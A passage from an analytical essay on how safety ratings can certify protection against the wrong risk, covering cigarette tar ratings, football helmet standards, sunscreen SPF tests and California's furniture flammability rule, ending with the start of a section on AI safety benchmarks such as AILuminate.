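Kozlowski and O'Connor, two critics of the official test, had proposed a compensating test, in which the machine takes larger and more frequent puffs from brands with less nicotine, for example 60 millilitres every 40 seconds for a 0.5 mg cigarette. In the Waterloo study, this regime came close to human smoking on Matinee but drew far too little from the regular brands, for which it was not mainly designed. None of the four standard or proposed regimes gave yields that significantly predicted the cotinine in smokers'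 saliva. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the sample was small, the brands in the analysis all had similar ratings, and the standard test narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.07). Even the yields from recorded human puffs predicted cotinine only moderately well. A single number for a brand cannot reflect the large differences among the people who smoke it.

### What reaches the smoker

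Benowitz, Hall and colleagues (1983), in *Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine*, got a clearer answer by using a larger sample and a wider range of brands than earlier studies. They measured blood cotinine in 272 smokers and analysed the tobacco. Low-yield cigarettes contained tobacco with no less nicotine than the rest, and if anything more, since nicotine content and rated yield had a correlation of −0.53. The low ratings therefore came from the construction of the cigarette, and smokers could still extract plenty of nicotine.

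Most such studies used small groups that might not represent smokers in general. Jarvis (2001), in *Nicotine yield from machine-smoked cigarettes and nicotine intakes in smokers*, used a representative population survey and again found little or no relation between nicotine intake and machine yield. In Japan, Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa (2004), in *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, measured cotinine in the urine of 458 male smokers. The nicotine yields on their packets varied 11-fold, but their cotinine levels varied less than twofold.

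Surveys like these compare people who chose their own brands, and a heavily addicted smoker may choose differently from a light one. Experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning the brands. Benowitz reviews a study of 11 smokers in a hospital research ward who spent four days on Camel (15.4 mg of tar) and four on True (4.6 mg). They took in similar amounts of nicotine and carbon monoxide on both brands. Their urine also had a similar tendency to cause mutations, which is a rough sign of exposure to carcinogens.

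In a companion study, smoking Carlton, rated at 0.8 mg of tar and 0.1 mg of nicotine, reduced nicotine intake by 56 percent, carbon monoxide by 36 percent and the mutagenic activity by 49 percent compared with smoking Camel. The lowest ratings therefore reflected some reduction in exposure, at least for people who smoked an assigned brand for a few days, but much less than buyers would have supposed. Carlton's nicotine rating was 90 percent lower than Camel's, and in 1995 the Commission settled charges against Carlton's maker over advertisements claiming that ten packs of Carlton gave a smoker less tar than one pack of certain other brands.

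Nicotine is not what gives smokers cancer, so low-tar cigarettes that delivered the same nicotine could still have been safer if they delivered fewer carcinogens. Hecht, in *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens*, found that smokers of regular cigarettes (above 14.5 mg of tar), light ones (above 6.5 and up to 14.5 mg) and ultralight ones (6.5 mg or less) took in similar amounts of lung carcinogens.

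### Lung cancer deaths by tar rating

Deaths are the most important criterion. Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, used a 1982 survey in which the American Cancer Society asked more than a million adults whether they smoked, and which brand. They looked up the tar rating of each smoker's brand and followed 364,239 men and 576,535 women, including people who had never smoked, for six years. Lung cancer killed 2,622 of the men and 1,406 of the women. The table compares smokers' lung cancer death rates with the rate among smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes, adjusted for age, education, diet, occupation and other differences.

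| Tar rating | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mg or more, no filter | 1.44 (1.20–1.73) | 1.64 (1.26–2.15) |
| 15–21 mg | 1 | 1 |
| 8–14 mg | 1.02 (0.90–1.16) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| 7 mg or less | 1.17 (0.95–1.45) | 0.98 (0.80–1.21) |

Below 22 mg, smokers could learn nothing useful about their risk of lung cancer from the tar rating. The confidence intervals don't rule out that very low tar reduced the risk slightly, by up to 5 percent in men and 20 percent in women. For comparison, men who had quit by age 35 had about 6 percent of the risk of men who still smoked medium-tar brands.

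Harris and colleagues recorded each smoker's brand only once. Smokers of very low-tar cigarettes had used their brand for an average of four or five years, a short time for a disease that takes decades to develop. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only people who had smoked the same brand for ten years or more. They could not study people who had smoked low-tar cigarettes since adolescence. In a smaller follow-up, smokers of low-tar brands were more likely to quit later, which would have made those brands look safer than they were. Harris disclosed in the paper that he had testified for plaintiffs in tobacco cases.

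Other researchers had found that lung cancer risk was higher among smokers of higher-tar cigarettes. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates from nine studies and found that the risk was 42 percent higher in the highest tar group than in the lowest (95 percent interval 18 to 71 percent). *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* linked the fall in mortality to lower tar, but it relied on national totals and relatively few deaths in the younger generations.

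These findings conflict with the table less than they appear to. Harris and colleagues point out that comparing only the highest and lowest groups can hide a nonlinear relation. If unfiltered cigarettes are worse than all the others, and the others are equally bad, the highest group will do worse than the lowest even though switching from 18 mg to 5 mg does not reduce harm. Thun and Burns, in *Health impact of “reduced yield” cigarettes*, likewise describe studies that found a lower risk when the comparison was with unfiltered cigarettes, and for lung cancer but not other diseases. Even the gap between filtered and unfiltered brands may partly reflect differences between the people who smoke them.

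The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, gathered the evidence in *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001). Its panel concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. It also found that smokers could not use the official yields to predict how much tar and nicotine they would inhale from a brand, or which of two brands would give them more.

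Ventilated cigarettes may even have caused additional lung cancers. As tar ratings fell, adenocarcinoma, a cancer that tends to arise in the outer parts of the lung, became more common among smokers. Harris and colleagues suggest that deeper inhalation of diluted smoke may have contributed by carrying fine particles further into the lung. They also cite changes in how tobacco was cured and blended, which increased certain nitrosamines, potent carcinogens that the tar rating predicts poorly. The first explanation would mean that the design that improved the rating also caused cancers, while the second would mean that the rating missed a separate change in the tobacco. Both changes happened over the same decades, so national trends cannot easily separate their effects, and the role of ventilation remains in dispute.

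### Honest error and what the companies knew

The assumption that less tar would mean less cancer was reasonable in 1966. The Public Health Service shared it, and later evidence partly supports it, since smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a higher risk. The Commission also said openly that its machine did not smoke like a person. Peeler writes that even in the mid-1980s the Commission kept the system partly because epidemiologists thought falling tar might explain some recent reductions in lung cancer deaths.

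Ignorance is a weaker excuse for relying on the ratings in later years. In 1981 Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette received a tar rating of 1 mg. Its filter had ventilation channels that stayed open in the testing machine, but competitors complained that smokers' lips crushed or covered them. The Commission revoked the rating, estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 mg, and asked publicly in 1983 how much smokers compensated for low-yield cigarettes generally. Benowitz and colleagues published their cotinine measurements the same year. Under Cronbach and Meehl's stop-sign rule, people should have stopped relying on the ratings at about this point, at least until someone reconciled them with the blood tests. The Commission found no agreement on a better test and left the method unchanged.

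The companies' replies in the 1980s varied with their interests. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands said that compensation was irrelevant to the test method. Brown & Williamson, which was defending Barclay in court, argued that the whole system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The judge rejected this argument because the company had not shown that the ratings failed to compare brands smoked in the same way.

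Manufacturers privately had much better information. *Cigarette Yields and Human Exposure* reports that they routinely tested products with machines that reproduced recorded human puffs, and designed cigarettes that gave low readings in the official test but far more smoke to people. In a statement published with the 2008 withdrawal, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz cited decades-old company research which had found that people did not take in less smoke from lower-yield cigarettes. The companies had never shown this research to the Commission. In a racketeering case brought by the Justice Department, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful while recognising internally that they were not. An appeals court largely upheld her judgment in 2009.

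The Commission publicly described compensation in a 1983 notice, but the companies concealed how well they understood it and how far they had built their products around it. According to a British American Tobacco document, governments also knew about compensation but were "reluctant to change" because they had no alternative test to offer. The original mistake in the harm model was honest, but the companies profited from it for decades while regulators hesitated to act on what they knew.

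### The rating as a legal defence

Smokers of light cigarettes began to sue under state consumer protection laws, and the companies cited the Commission's actions in their defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008) describes one such case, *Price v. Philip Morris*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2005. The court relied partly on the 1966 guidance and the Commission's settlements with other companies. It held that the Commission had "specifically authorized" words such as "light" and "low tar" if a clear statement of the tar and nicotine content accompanied them, and that Philip Morris was therefore not liable under the state's fraud law.

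In *Altria Group v. Good*, Philip Morris told the US Supreme Court that the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to disclose tar and nicotine yields and had authorised descriptive words such as "light". The Commission disagreed, and the federal government told the Court that the Commission had done neither. The Commission's guidance had only described the evidence needed to support a plain statement of yields, and it had expressly excluded health claims. In December 2008 the Court ruled five to four that federal law did not prevent the smokers from suing under state law.

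The two cases show a problem that the Commission had not foreseen. Its conditions were meant to keep the number separate from any promise of safety, but companies could use the number's official origin as a defence when customers complained that they had been promised safety.

### The withdrawal and current rules

The Commission asked the National Cancer Institute for help in 1994 and proposed a second, more intensive test in 1997. Public health agencies then asked the Commission to wait, because new studies cast doubt on the assumption that lower yields were safer. In July 2008 the Commission proposed to withdraw the guidance. Of the 36 comments, 27 supported the proposal and seven opposed it, including those from the four largest US manufacturers. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby in which each company would choose its own test. Others proposed disclaimers, such as "results may vary".

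The commissioners voted 4–0 to withdraw the guidance, effective 26 November 2008. They no longer accepted its premise that the ratings would help smokers reduce their risk, and they thought the numbers were likely to mislead people who expected proportionately less tar from a lower-rated brand. They doubted that disclaimers would be enough to prevent this. They also saw no reason to wait for a better test, since scientists had not agreed on one and nobody could say when they would. Official backing was also a problem, because advertisements presented the numbers as results "by FTC method" while the Commission was telling consumers not to trust them.

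After the decision, companies could still publish tar figures that were truthful and not misleading, but they could no longer cite the Commission's approval. In 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products and prohibited the words "light", "mild" and "low" on cigarettes unless the agency specifically allowed them. The prohibition took effect in 2010.

Regulators in the United States and the European Union still collect machine-measured cigarette yields, but smokers no longer receive them as advice. No new tar rating for consumers has replaced the old one in the United States. *Trends in Manufacturer-Reported Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes Sold in the United States* (Kuiper, Coats and colleagues, 2020) analysed machine-measured yields that manufacturers had reported to the Federal Trade Commission for 2013 to 2016. The European Union has kept legal limits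 of 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide under the ISO method, but since 2016 it has barred companies from printing the yields on packets.

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a limit of 0.7 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco, which would apply to the tobacco's nicotine content rather than the amount a machine draws out. Smokers of ventilated cigarettes could recover their usual dose because the tobacco still contained it, but the proposed limit would remove most of that nicotine.

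## Football helmets, sunscreen and furniture

Tobacco companies hid what they knew, and their dishonesty can distract from the tar test's part in what went wrong. Deceit played a smaller part with football helmets, sunscreen and upholstered furniture. Laboratories tested all three accurately for decades, while researchers changed their minds about how people get hurt.

These cases are well known because people's understanding of the harm changed. They can show how a label comes to certify protection against the wrong risk, but not how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require taking a random sample of safety labels, including rarely discussed ones such as those on ladders and smoke alarms, and comparing each with injury records.

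### The 1973 helmet standard

In 1968, 36 players in American high school and college football died from head and neck injuries. In response, sports associations, college health officials and manufacturers met in 1970 to plan the National Operating Committee on Standards for Athletic Equipment (NOCSAE), according to its *History*. Helmet tests at the time were designed for vehicle crash helmets, which only have to work once, while a football helmet has to withstand repeated blows over several seasons. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit built a dummy head with a rubber skin and a glycerin-filled cavity in place of the brain, and NOCSAE published its first standard in 1973.

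In the drop test, a technician fits the helmet to the dummy head and drops both onto a firm pad. Sensors record the head's acceleration a, in multiples of gravity (g), and the laboratory calculates the Severity Index,

SI = ∫ a(t)^2.5 dt,

with time in seconds. The exponent makes short, violent stops count for much more than long, gentle ones. A head that slows down at a steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds scores 1,000. If thicker padding halves the deceleration and doubles the time, the head loses the same speed but scores only about 350.

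NOCSAE first set the limit at a score of 1,500 and later lowered it to 1,200, which is still the limit in its *Standard Performance Specification for Newly Manufactured Football Helmets* (2024). The fastest drops reach 5.46 metres per second, the speed of a fall from about 1.5 metres. The technician repeats them on the front, side, rear, top and other parts of the helmet. *Hockey STAR* (Rowson, Rowson and Duma, 2015) traces the measures in such standards to skull fractures in human cadavers and to experiments on animals.

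The standard seems to have worked. In 1975 a company that reconditioned used helmets ran the drop test on its customers' helmets, most of them older than the standard, and 84 percent failed. Colleges required certified helmets from 1978 and high schools from 1980. Fatal head injuries had fallen markedly by 1985, and 1990 was the first season without a death since official records began in 1931. NOCSAE also credits better medical care, better coaching and rules against spearing, in which a player rams an opponent with the top of his helmet. Its figures count deaths, not skull fractures, and have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the fall was due to helmets. But the test targeted severe head injuries and the worst of them became rare, a better result than the tar rating achieved.

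### From skull fracture to concussion

Doctors once thought that a concussion caused only temporary symptoms. When research began to link repeated concussions with degenerative brain disease, players and parents wanted to know which helmet would prevent concussions, but they could not learn this from the drop test. The test is pass or fail, so a helmet that scores 1,190 gets the same certificate as one that scores 400. It also measured only linear acceleration, which is how quickly the head speeds up or slows down in a straight line. According to the review *Sport-Related Concussion*, linear acceleration briefly raises the pressure inside the skull, while rotation strains the brain tissue. Researchers think rotation is the main cause of concussion, and helmets reduce it less than they reduce linear acceleration.

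The helmet certificate is still sound evidence about severe head injuries, and NOCSAE does not claim that certified helmets prevent concussion. Its current standard requires a warning on the outside of the shell that "helmets cannot prevent concussion/brain injury". A parent who buys a certified helmet to prevent concussion has misread the certificate, but parents had no better guide until 2011.

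### Virginia Tech's STAR rating

In that year engineers at Virginia Tech published a rating called STAR, for Summation of Tests for the Analysis of Risk. In its original form for football,

STAR = Σ E(L, H) × R(a).

The sum runs over four places on the helmet (L) and five drop heights from 12 to 60 inches (H). E is how many such blows a player takes in a season, which the engineers estimated from sensors in players' helmets. R is the probability that the resulting peak acceleration, a, causes a concussion. The total is the predicted number of concussions per player per season, which the engineers convert into stars. This is the expected-harm sum for one type of injury, whose severity they treat as constant.

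Rowson and Duma (2012), in *The Virginia Tech Response*, give the risk curve as

R(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(9.805 − 0.051a)).

The predicted risk is about 0.07 percent for a blow of 50 g, 0.9 percent for 100 g and 10 percent for 150 g. A helmet that reduces a 150 g blow to 100 g therefore cuts the predicted risk from that blow by about 90 percent.

STAR gave four stars to the Riddell Revolution and one star to the older Riddell VSR4, and predicted 54 percent fewer concussions with the Revolution than with the VSR4. Rowson, Duma and colleagues (2014) checked this prediction in *Can helmet design reduce the risk of concussion in football?*, using records of 1,833 players from eight college teams. The players wore helmets with built-in accelerometers in every practice and game they took part in between 2005 and 2010, and team doctors or athletic trainers diagnosed the concussions.

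| | VSR4 (one star) | Revolution (four stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded head impacts | 322,725 | 958,719 |
| Diagnosed concussions | 27 | 37 |
| Concussions per 100,000 impacts (95% interval) | 8.37 (5.70–12.2) | 3.86 (2.78–5.34) |
| Share of players with a concussion | 4.47% | 2.82% |

The rate per impact was 53.9 percent lower with the Revolution, almost exactly as predicted. The 95 percent interval ran from 24 to 72 percent, so the close match is partly luck. Two earlier comparisons had found reductions of 31 percent among high school players and 85 percent among 308 players at Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech was also one of the eight teams in the larger study.

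The size of the reduction depends somewhat on whether concussions are counted per impact or per player. The share of players who had a concussion was only 37 percent lower with the Revolution. Its wearers recorded more impacts per season, and if many of the extra ones were light, counting per impact makes the helmet look more protective than it is. When Rowson and colleagues compared players and adjusted for how many impacts each had taken, the difference remained statistically significant, though not by much (P = 0.03).

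Nobody assigned the helmets at random, and the mix of models differed between teams. The people making the diagnoses also differed between teams, and Duma told MomsTeam, a youth sports website, that this was probably the main reason the result differed from the earlier 85 percent. Even so, the study is a real test of criterion validity, which few safety ratings have had. Because college rules required certified helmets, the study also suggests that two models with the same certificate can differ about twofold in how often their wearers are concussed.

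### The critics of STAR

NOCSAE's executive director, Mike Oliver, told MomsTeam that the study could not show that five stars were better than four, because it covered only two models by one manufacturer, one with four stars and the other with one. A statistical review for NOCSAE had found no significant difference between helmets with three, four and five stars. Oliver also objected that the study left out data from before 2005 and after 2010, and that the sensor company filtered out some impacts using a method it did not disclose. He pointed out that concussions had increased even though larger, better padded helmets like the Revolution had replaced the older designs everywhere.

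That last point is weak evidence against the rating, because doctors and players had also become much more alert to concussion, so diagnoses would have risen even if injuries had not. The objection about the two models is stronger. The study supports choosing a four-star helmet over a one-star helmet of that generation, but buyers today usually choose between helmets with much closer scores.

Critics also faulted STAR for ignoring rotation. Albert King, a biomechanics researcher at Wayne State, did so in a letter to the journal that had published the rating. Rowson and Duma replied that a helmet which reduces linear acceleration also reduces rotation in the vast majority of impacts, and that King's own work had found linear acceleration to be a slightly better predictor of concussion. They also accused him of concealing that Xenith, which made one of the rated helmets, had hired him as a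 paid consultant to criticise the ratings. King told the journal that he had received no personal compensation for the letter. Most people in the dispute had a stake in it. Some researchers on the 2014 study had a financial interest in the sensors, and NOCSAE, whose standard competed with STAR for attention, had helped to fund the research.

On the science, the Virginia Tech engineers soon moved towards their critics. Their hockey rating of 2015 uses a risk curve that includes rotational acceleration, α, in radians per second squared:

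R(a, α) = 1 / (1 + e^(10.2 − 0.0433a − 0.000873α + 0.00000092aα)).

For a blow with a linear acceleration of 100 g, this curve puts the risk of concussion at about 3 percent if the rotational acceleration is 3,000 rad/s² and about 23 percent if it is 6,000 rad/s². The original football rating would have scored both blows the same because it used only linear acceleration. The Virginia Tech Helmet Lab now rates football helmets with 48 pendulum tests that measure both kinds of acceleration. The revised method uses a better model of harm, but the 2014 study tested the original method's predictions.

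### Repeated smaller impacts

While engineers refined their estimates of concussion risk, other researchers began to doubt that concussion was the right harm to measure. Chronic traumatic encephalopathy, or CTE, is a degenerative brain disease that pathologists diagnose after death from deposits of a protein called tau. In *Leveraging football accelerometer data to quantify associations between repetitive head impacts* (2023), Daneshvar, Nair and colleagues studied the brains of 631 former football players, 451 of whom had CTE. These players had not worn sensors, so the researchers combined 34 studies that used sensors in other players' helmets to estimate how many head impacts a player would have taken at each position and level of play, and how hard those impacts would have been.

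Every additional 1,000 estimated impacts was associated with 21 percent higher odds of CTE, and every additional 10,000 g of acceleration, summed over a career, with 20 percent higher odds. Cumulative acceleration predicted the disease better than years of play or the number of impacts. The number of concussions that relatives reported did not predict it. Daneshvar told the New York Times that concussions were "basically noise", according to Axios' *Study* (2023).

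That goes further than the data allow. Relatives reported anywhere from no concussions to 5,000, and Daneshvar and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large could hide a real relation. The donors were not typical players, since families often approach a brain bank because they suspect a problem. The researchers also had to estimate professional players' exposure from college data. The evidence for cumulative impacts is more convincing, because the pathologists did not know the players' histories, and errors in the exposure estimates were more likely to weaken the relation than create it.

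If the finding is right, STAR gives too little weight to ordinary blows. Ten blows of 20 g add 200 g to a player's lifetime total, twice as much as one blow of 100 g, but STAR's original risk curve gives the ten together only about a sixth of the weight of the single blow. A manufacturer could therefore earn a better score with padding that works mainly in rare, hard impacts. Nobody has shown that manufacturers do this, and a helmet that reduces acceleration at every level would help with both injuries. Daneshvar and colleagues did not compare helmets. They suggest shorter exposure and fewer, lighter impacts, which depend more on the rules of play and practice than on equipment.

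### The 2025 star thresholds and the current standard

Virginia Tech's ratings also became saturated. The engineers gave five stars to one football helmet in 2011. Manufacturers then designed new helmets to the test, which the engineers reported with approval in *Virginia Tech updates football helmet ratings, five new helmets meet 5-star mark* (Medical Xpress, 2014). By July 2025, 33 of the 35 adult helmets had five stars. *Virginia Tech Helmet Ratings Memorandum* (Rowson, Begonia and colleagues, 2025) therefore lowered the score a helmet must stay under for five stars from 10.0 to 1.8, which left 11 helmets with five stars. Four helmets now get no stars because they score 7.4 or more, and the old distribution implies that two of them previously had five.

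Those two helmets protect as well as they did before. Under the new method, four and five stars go to the better half of the helmets on the list, so a star rating shows how a helmet compares with its competitors rather than a fixed level of risk. The change makes it easier to pick out the best scores, but it provides no new evidence on whether players in the best helmets have fewer concussions than players in the next best. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Virginia Tech’s STAR helmet ratings*, on the similar scheme for cyclists, warns that changes made to improve a helmet's score might not reduce concussions in actual use. It supports the ratings anyway, because the established standards bodies had done so little about concussion. It also reminds buyers that surviving a potentially fatal blow, which the ratings do not test, matters more than avoiding a concussion.

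NOCSAE has since added rotation to its standard, in a revision that took effect in November 2019 after several postponements. A pneumatic ram now strikes the helmeted dummy head in six places at 6 metres per second, and the head sits on a flexible neck so that it can turn. No blow may exceed a Severity Index of 1,200, and rotational acceleration on the medium-sized head may not exceed 6,000 radians per second squared. NOCSAE had said in 2013 that nobody had found a threshold at which rotation causes injury. The new limit is not a safe level either. On the hockey risk curve, a 100 g blow at that limit has a 23 percent chance of causing concussion. NOCSAE has kept the warning on the shell. A separate standard for youth helmets will take effect in March 2027, according to Sports Destinations, because younger players face different risks.

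### What SPF leaves out

The sun protection factor, or SPF, is measured on human skin. *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing* (2012), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, requires valid results from at least ten volunteers. A technician spreads sunscreen on part of each volunteer's back, at 2 milligrams per square centimetre, waits at least 15 minutes and shines an ultraviolet lamp on the area. The SPF is the smallest dose of light that reddens the protected skin divided by the smallest dose that reddens bare skin.

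The ultraviolet light in sunlight that reaches the skin falls into two bands, UVB (wavelengths of about 290 to 320 nanometres) and UVA (320 to 400). The lamp in the SPF test roughly matches sunlight, with UVA making up at least 80 percent of its ultraviolet output, but the technician looks for redness, which comes mainly from UVB. A sunscreen can therefore get a high SPF while letting through much of the UVA. NEJM Clinician, a news service for doctors, wrote in 2011 of "overwhelming evidence" that UVA also contributes to skin ageing and to the three main skin cancers, including melanoma.

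The sunscreen tests left out a way sunlight causes harm, and this was worse than a gap in the label because sunburn prompts people to seek shade. A sunscreen that blocks the burning rays and little else removes that warning without preventing the other damage.

The agency recognised the problem long before it fixed it. Its 1993 proposal explained why UVA protection mattered but let manufacturers claim "broad spectrum" protection based on any of several published tests (FDA, 2011). In 1997 Congress gave the agency 18 months to issue sunscreen rules. That was too little time to settle on a UVA test, so the 1999 rules covered only sunburn. In 2007 the agency proposed a separate star rating for UVA, but in 2011, after nearly 2,900 public comments, it dropped that plan and adopted a single pass mark.

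To pass, a laboratory spreads the sunscreen on a plastic plate and measures its absorbance A at each wavelength λ. The critical wavelength λc is the point below which 90 percent of the total absorbance lies:

∫ from 290 to λc of A(λ) dλ = 0.9 × ∫ from 290 to 400 of A(λ) dλ.

A broad-spectrum sunscreen needs a critical wavelength of at least 370 nanometres. A product that absorbs evenly from 290 to 400 nanometres would have a critical wavelength of 389, while one that absorbs evenly from 290 to 350 and not at all beyond that would have one of 344 and fail.

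Doubling the absorbance at every wavelength does not change the result, so the test measures how protection is spread across the spectrum, not how much there is. The agency answers that the test works together with SPF, because if the balance between the bands is acceptable, a higher SPF also means more UVA protection. But a sunscreen can pass with quite uneven protection. An idealised sunscreen with one constant absorbance in the UVB band and another in the UVA band passes if its UVA absorbance is at least 14 percent of its UVB absorbance.

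A broad-spectrum sunscreen with an SPF of 15 or more may carry a claim that it reduces the risk of skin cancer and early ageing if people use it as directed along with other sun protection. All other sunscreens must carry a warning that the product "has been shown only to help prevent sunburn". If an SPF 50 sunscreen fails the UVA test, its manufacturer must therefore print the limits of the SPF rating on the package, which is much more than the Federal Trade Commission asked of cigarette companies.

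In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration proposed requiring every sunscreen with an SPF of 15 or more to be broad spectrum. Its average absorbance in the longer UVA wavelengths, from 340 to 400 nanometres, would also have to be at least 0.7 times its average across the whole range. For the idealised sunscreen, that would raise the required UVA absorbance from 14 to 39 percent of the UVB figure. The European Commission had recommended in 2006 that manufacturers measure UVA protection separately and make it at least a third of the SPF.

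### Two sunscreen trials

Even a better laboratory test would not measure what people do after they put on sunscreen. Autier and colleagues studied this in *Sunscreen Use and Duration of Sun Exposure* (1999). Before the summer holidays of 1997, they gave 87 French and Swiss volunteers aged 18 to 24 a sunscreen of either SPF 10 or SPF 30, without telling them which. They asked the volunteers to record their time in the sun each day, and told them the study was about moles to avoid influencing their behaviour.

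Participants with SPF 30 sunscreen spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun, 25 percent more than the 58.2 hours for those with SPF 10. Most of the difference came from sunbathing. Both groups had about the same amount of sunburn. If the labels had described real use, the SPF 30 group should have received only about 42 percent of the SPF 10 group's burning dose, because they spent 25 percent more time in the sun with sunscreen three times as strong. But participants in both groups used an average of only about 72 grams of sunscreen in nearly three weeks. Covering an adult's whole body once at the thickness used in the laboratory test takes roughly 35 grams.

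Like smokers who drew harder on low-tar cigarettes, the sunbathers compensated for the protection, although they did not know which product they had. They may have stayed out until they noticed their skin starting to burn. If a sunscreen blocks UVB much better than UVA, staying out longer could increase the total UVA dose. The trial measured hours in the sun rather than cancers, and its volunteers were young people on holiday who wanted a tan.

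An Australian trial measured cancers. In 1992 Green and colleagues recruited 1,621 residents of Nambour, a town in Queensland, and randomly assigned half of them to apply a broad-spectrum SPF 16 sunscreen to the head, neck, arms and hands every day until 1996. The others used as much or as little sunscreen as they liked, because the researchers thought a placebo would be unethical. *Reduced Melanoma After Regular Sunscreen Use* (2011) reported that 11 people in the daily group and 22 in the other group had developed a melanoma by 2006. The hazard ratio was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.02. For invasive melanomas, the more dangerous kind, the numbers were 3 and 11.

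With so few cases, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the main result just missed statistical significance. In earlier results from the same trial, the daily group had about 39 percent fewer squamous cell tumours by 1996 but no fewer basal cell cancers, so a single claim about "skin cancer" covers diseases that sunscreen affected differently.

The two trials support different conclusions about sunscreen partly because their participants used it differently. The Nambour residents applied it every morning, whatever their plans, while the European students applied it to sunbathe. Daily sunscreen probably reduces the risk of squamous cell cancer and melanoma for people who live as the Nambour residents did, but a high SPF may protect a sunbather much less than the number implies. Neither trial tested whether sunscreens with a higher SPF prevent more cancer. Autier and colleagues compared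 two SPF values but didn't follow anyone long enough to see cancers, and Green and colleagues followed people for years but gave them only one product.

### California's foam test

Furniture labels failed in another way, because manufacturers passed the test by adding harmful chemicals. In 1975 California began to enforce Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), a flammability standard for upholstered furniture. In its best-known test, a technician held a small flame to a strip of bare polyurethane foam for 12 seconds. Ordinary foam burns readily, and the cheapest way to pass was to mix in flame retardants, often several percent of the foam's weight. Because California was too large a market to lose, many manufacturers used the same foam nationwide. Stapleton and colleagues (2012) tested foam from 102 American couches bought between 1985 and 2010 and found flame retardants in 85 percent of them.

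The chemicals escape from the foam into household dust, which people swallow. Small children swallow the most because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths. Until 2005 the most common of these chemicals was pentaBDE, a brominated compound that builds up in the body. Zota and colleagues (2008) found four to ten times as much of it in Californian house dust as researchers had reported elsewhere in North America, and nearly twice as much in Californians' blood as in other Americans'. Lam and colleagues (2017) combined studies of children and found that a tenfold increase in exposure was associated with a loss of 3.7 IQ points (95 percent interval 0.8 to 6.6). Such studies cannot rule out every other difference between families as the cause, but these agreed fairly well with one another and with animal experiments. After manufacturers gave up pentaBDE, many switched to chlorinated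 tris, which clothing makers had stopped using in children's pyjamas in the 1970s after laboratory tests suggested that it could cause cancer. California listed it as a carcinogen in 2011.

Parents might have accepted some of this risk for fewer fire deaths, but the evidence for that benefit was poor because the test did not reproduce the way furniture burns. Sofa foam is covered in fabric, and once the fabric is alight, the foam is exposed to a much larger flame than the one in the test. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission burned full-sized chairs and reported in 2012 that treated foam gave no practically significant advantage over untreated foam against open flames. Chairs with a fire-resistant barrier between the fabric and foam did much better. Most furniture fire deaths were in fires started by smouldering cigarettes, not open flames.

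The chemical industry responded by citing a 1988 study from the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Researchers set fire to rooms furnished with either flame-retarded or ordinary products and found that people would have had about 15 times as long to escape the flame-retarded rooms. The result was real but did not apply to ordinary sofas. Vytenis Babrauskas, the study's lead author, told the Chicago Tribune in 2012 that the chair in his experiment contained far more flame retardant than household furniture did. The Tribune also revealed that the three largest manufacturers of the chemicals funded Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that defended the standard before California legislators. Industry representatives argued more fairly that flame retardants are many different substances, and that harm from one does not prove harm from all.

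### The change to a smoulder test

California replaced the open-flame test in 2013. Under the new standard, TB 117-2013, a technician lays a lit cigarette on a small model of a seat, with the cover fabric over the filling, and checks whether it causes lasting smouldering. Manufacturers can usually pass by choosing a suitable fabric or barrier, without adding chemicals to the foam. The new test also more closely resembles the most common fatal fire and the furniture people sit on.

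Opponents objected that the new test ignored candles, matches and lighters. Chemtura, a flame retardant manufacturer, sued the state over the omission and lost. The objection has some merit, since open flames kill people and may cause a larger share of furniture fires as fewer people smoke. But it is a poor argument for the old test, which nominally covered open flames but gave little protection against them in a finished chair. A better open-flame test would have to use whole furniture, and the state would need to check how manufacturers passed it.

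Congress made the smoulder test a national standard from June 2021. California has also banned most flame retardants at levels above 0.1 percent by weight in new upholstered furniture since 2020. Neither rule applies to sofas that people already own or buy second-hand. Many of these still have a TB 117 tag under the seat, showing that the foam passed the flame test.

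## Reviews of what AI safety benchmarks test

Researchers eventually compared cigarette and helmet ratings with records of disease and injury. AI safety benchmarks are only a few years old, and records of the harms they target are sparse. Most researchers who have examined these benchmarks therefore started with the tests themselves, studying the content of the prompts, how a judge marks the answers and how the marks become a grade. This is mainly a study of what validity theory calls content validity.

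### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, looks much like a consumer safety rating. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the people who wrote an earlier version listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix them.

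*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only for some products.

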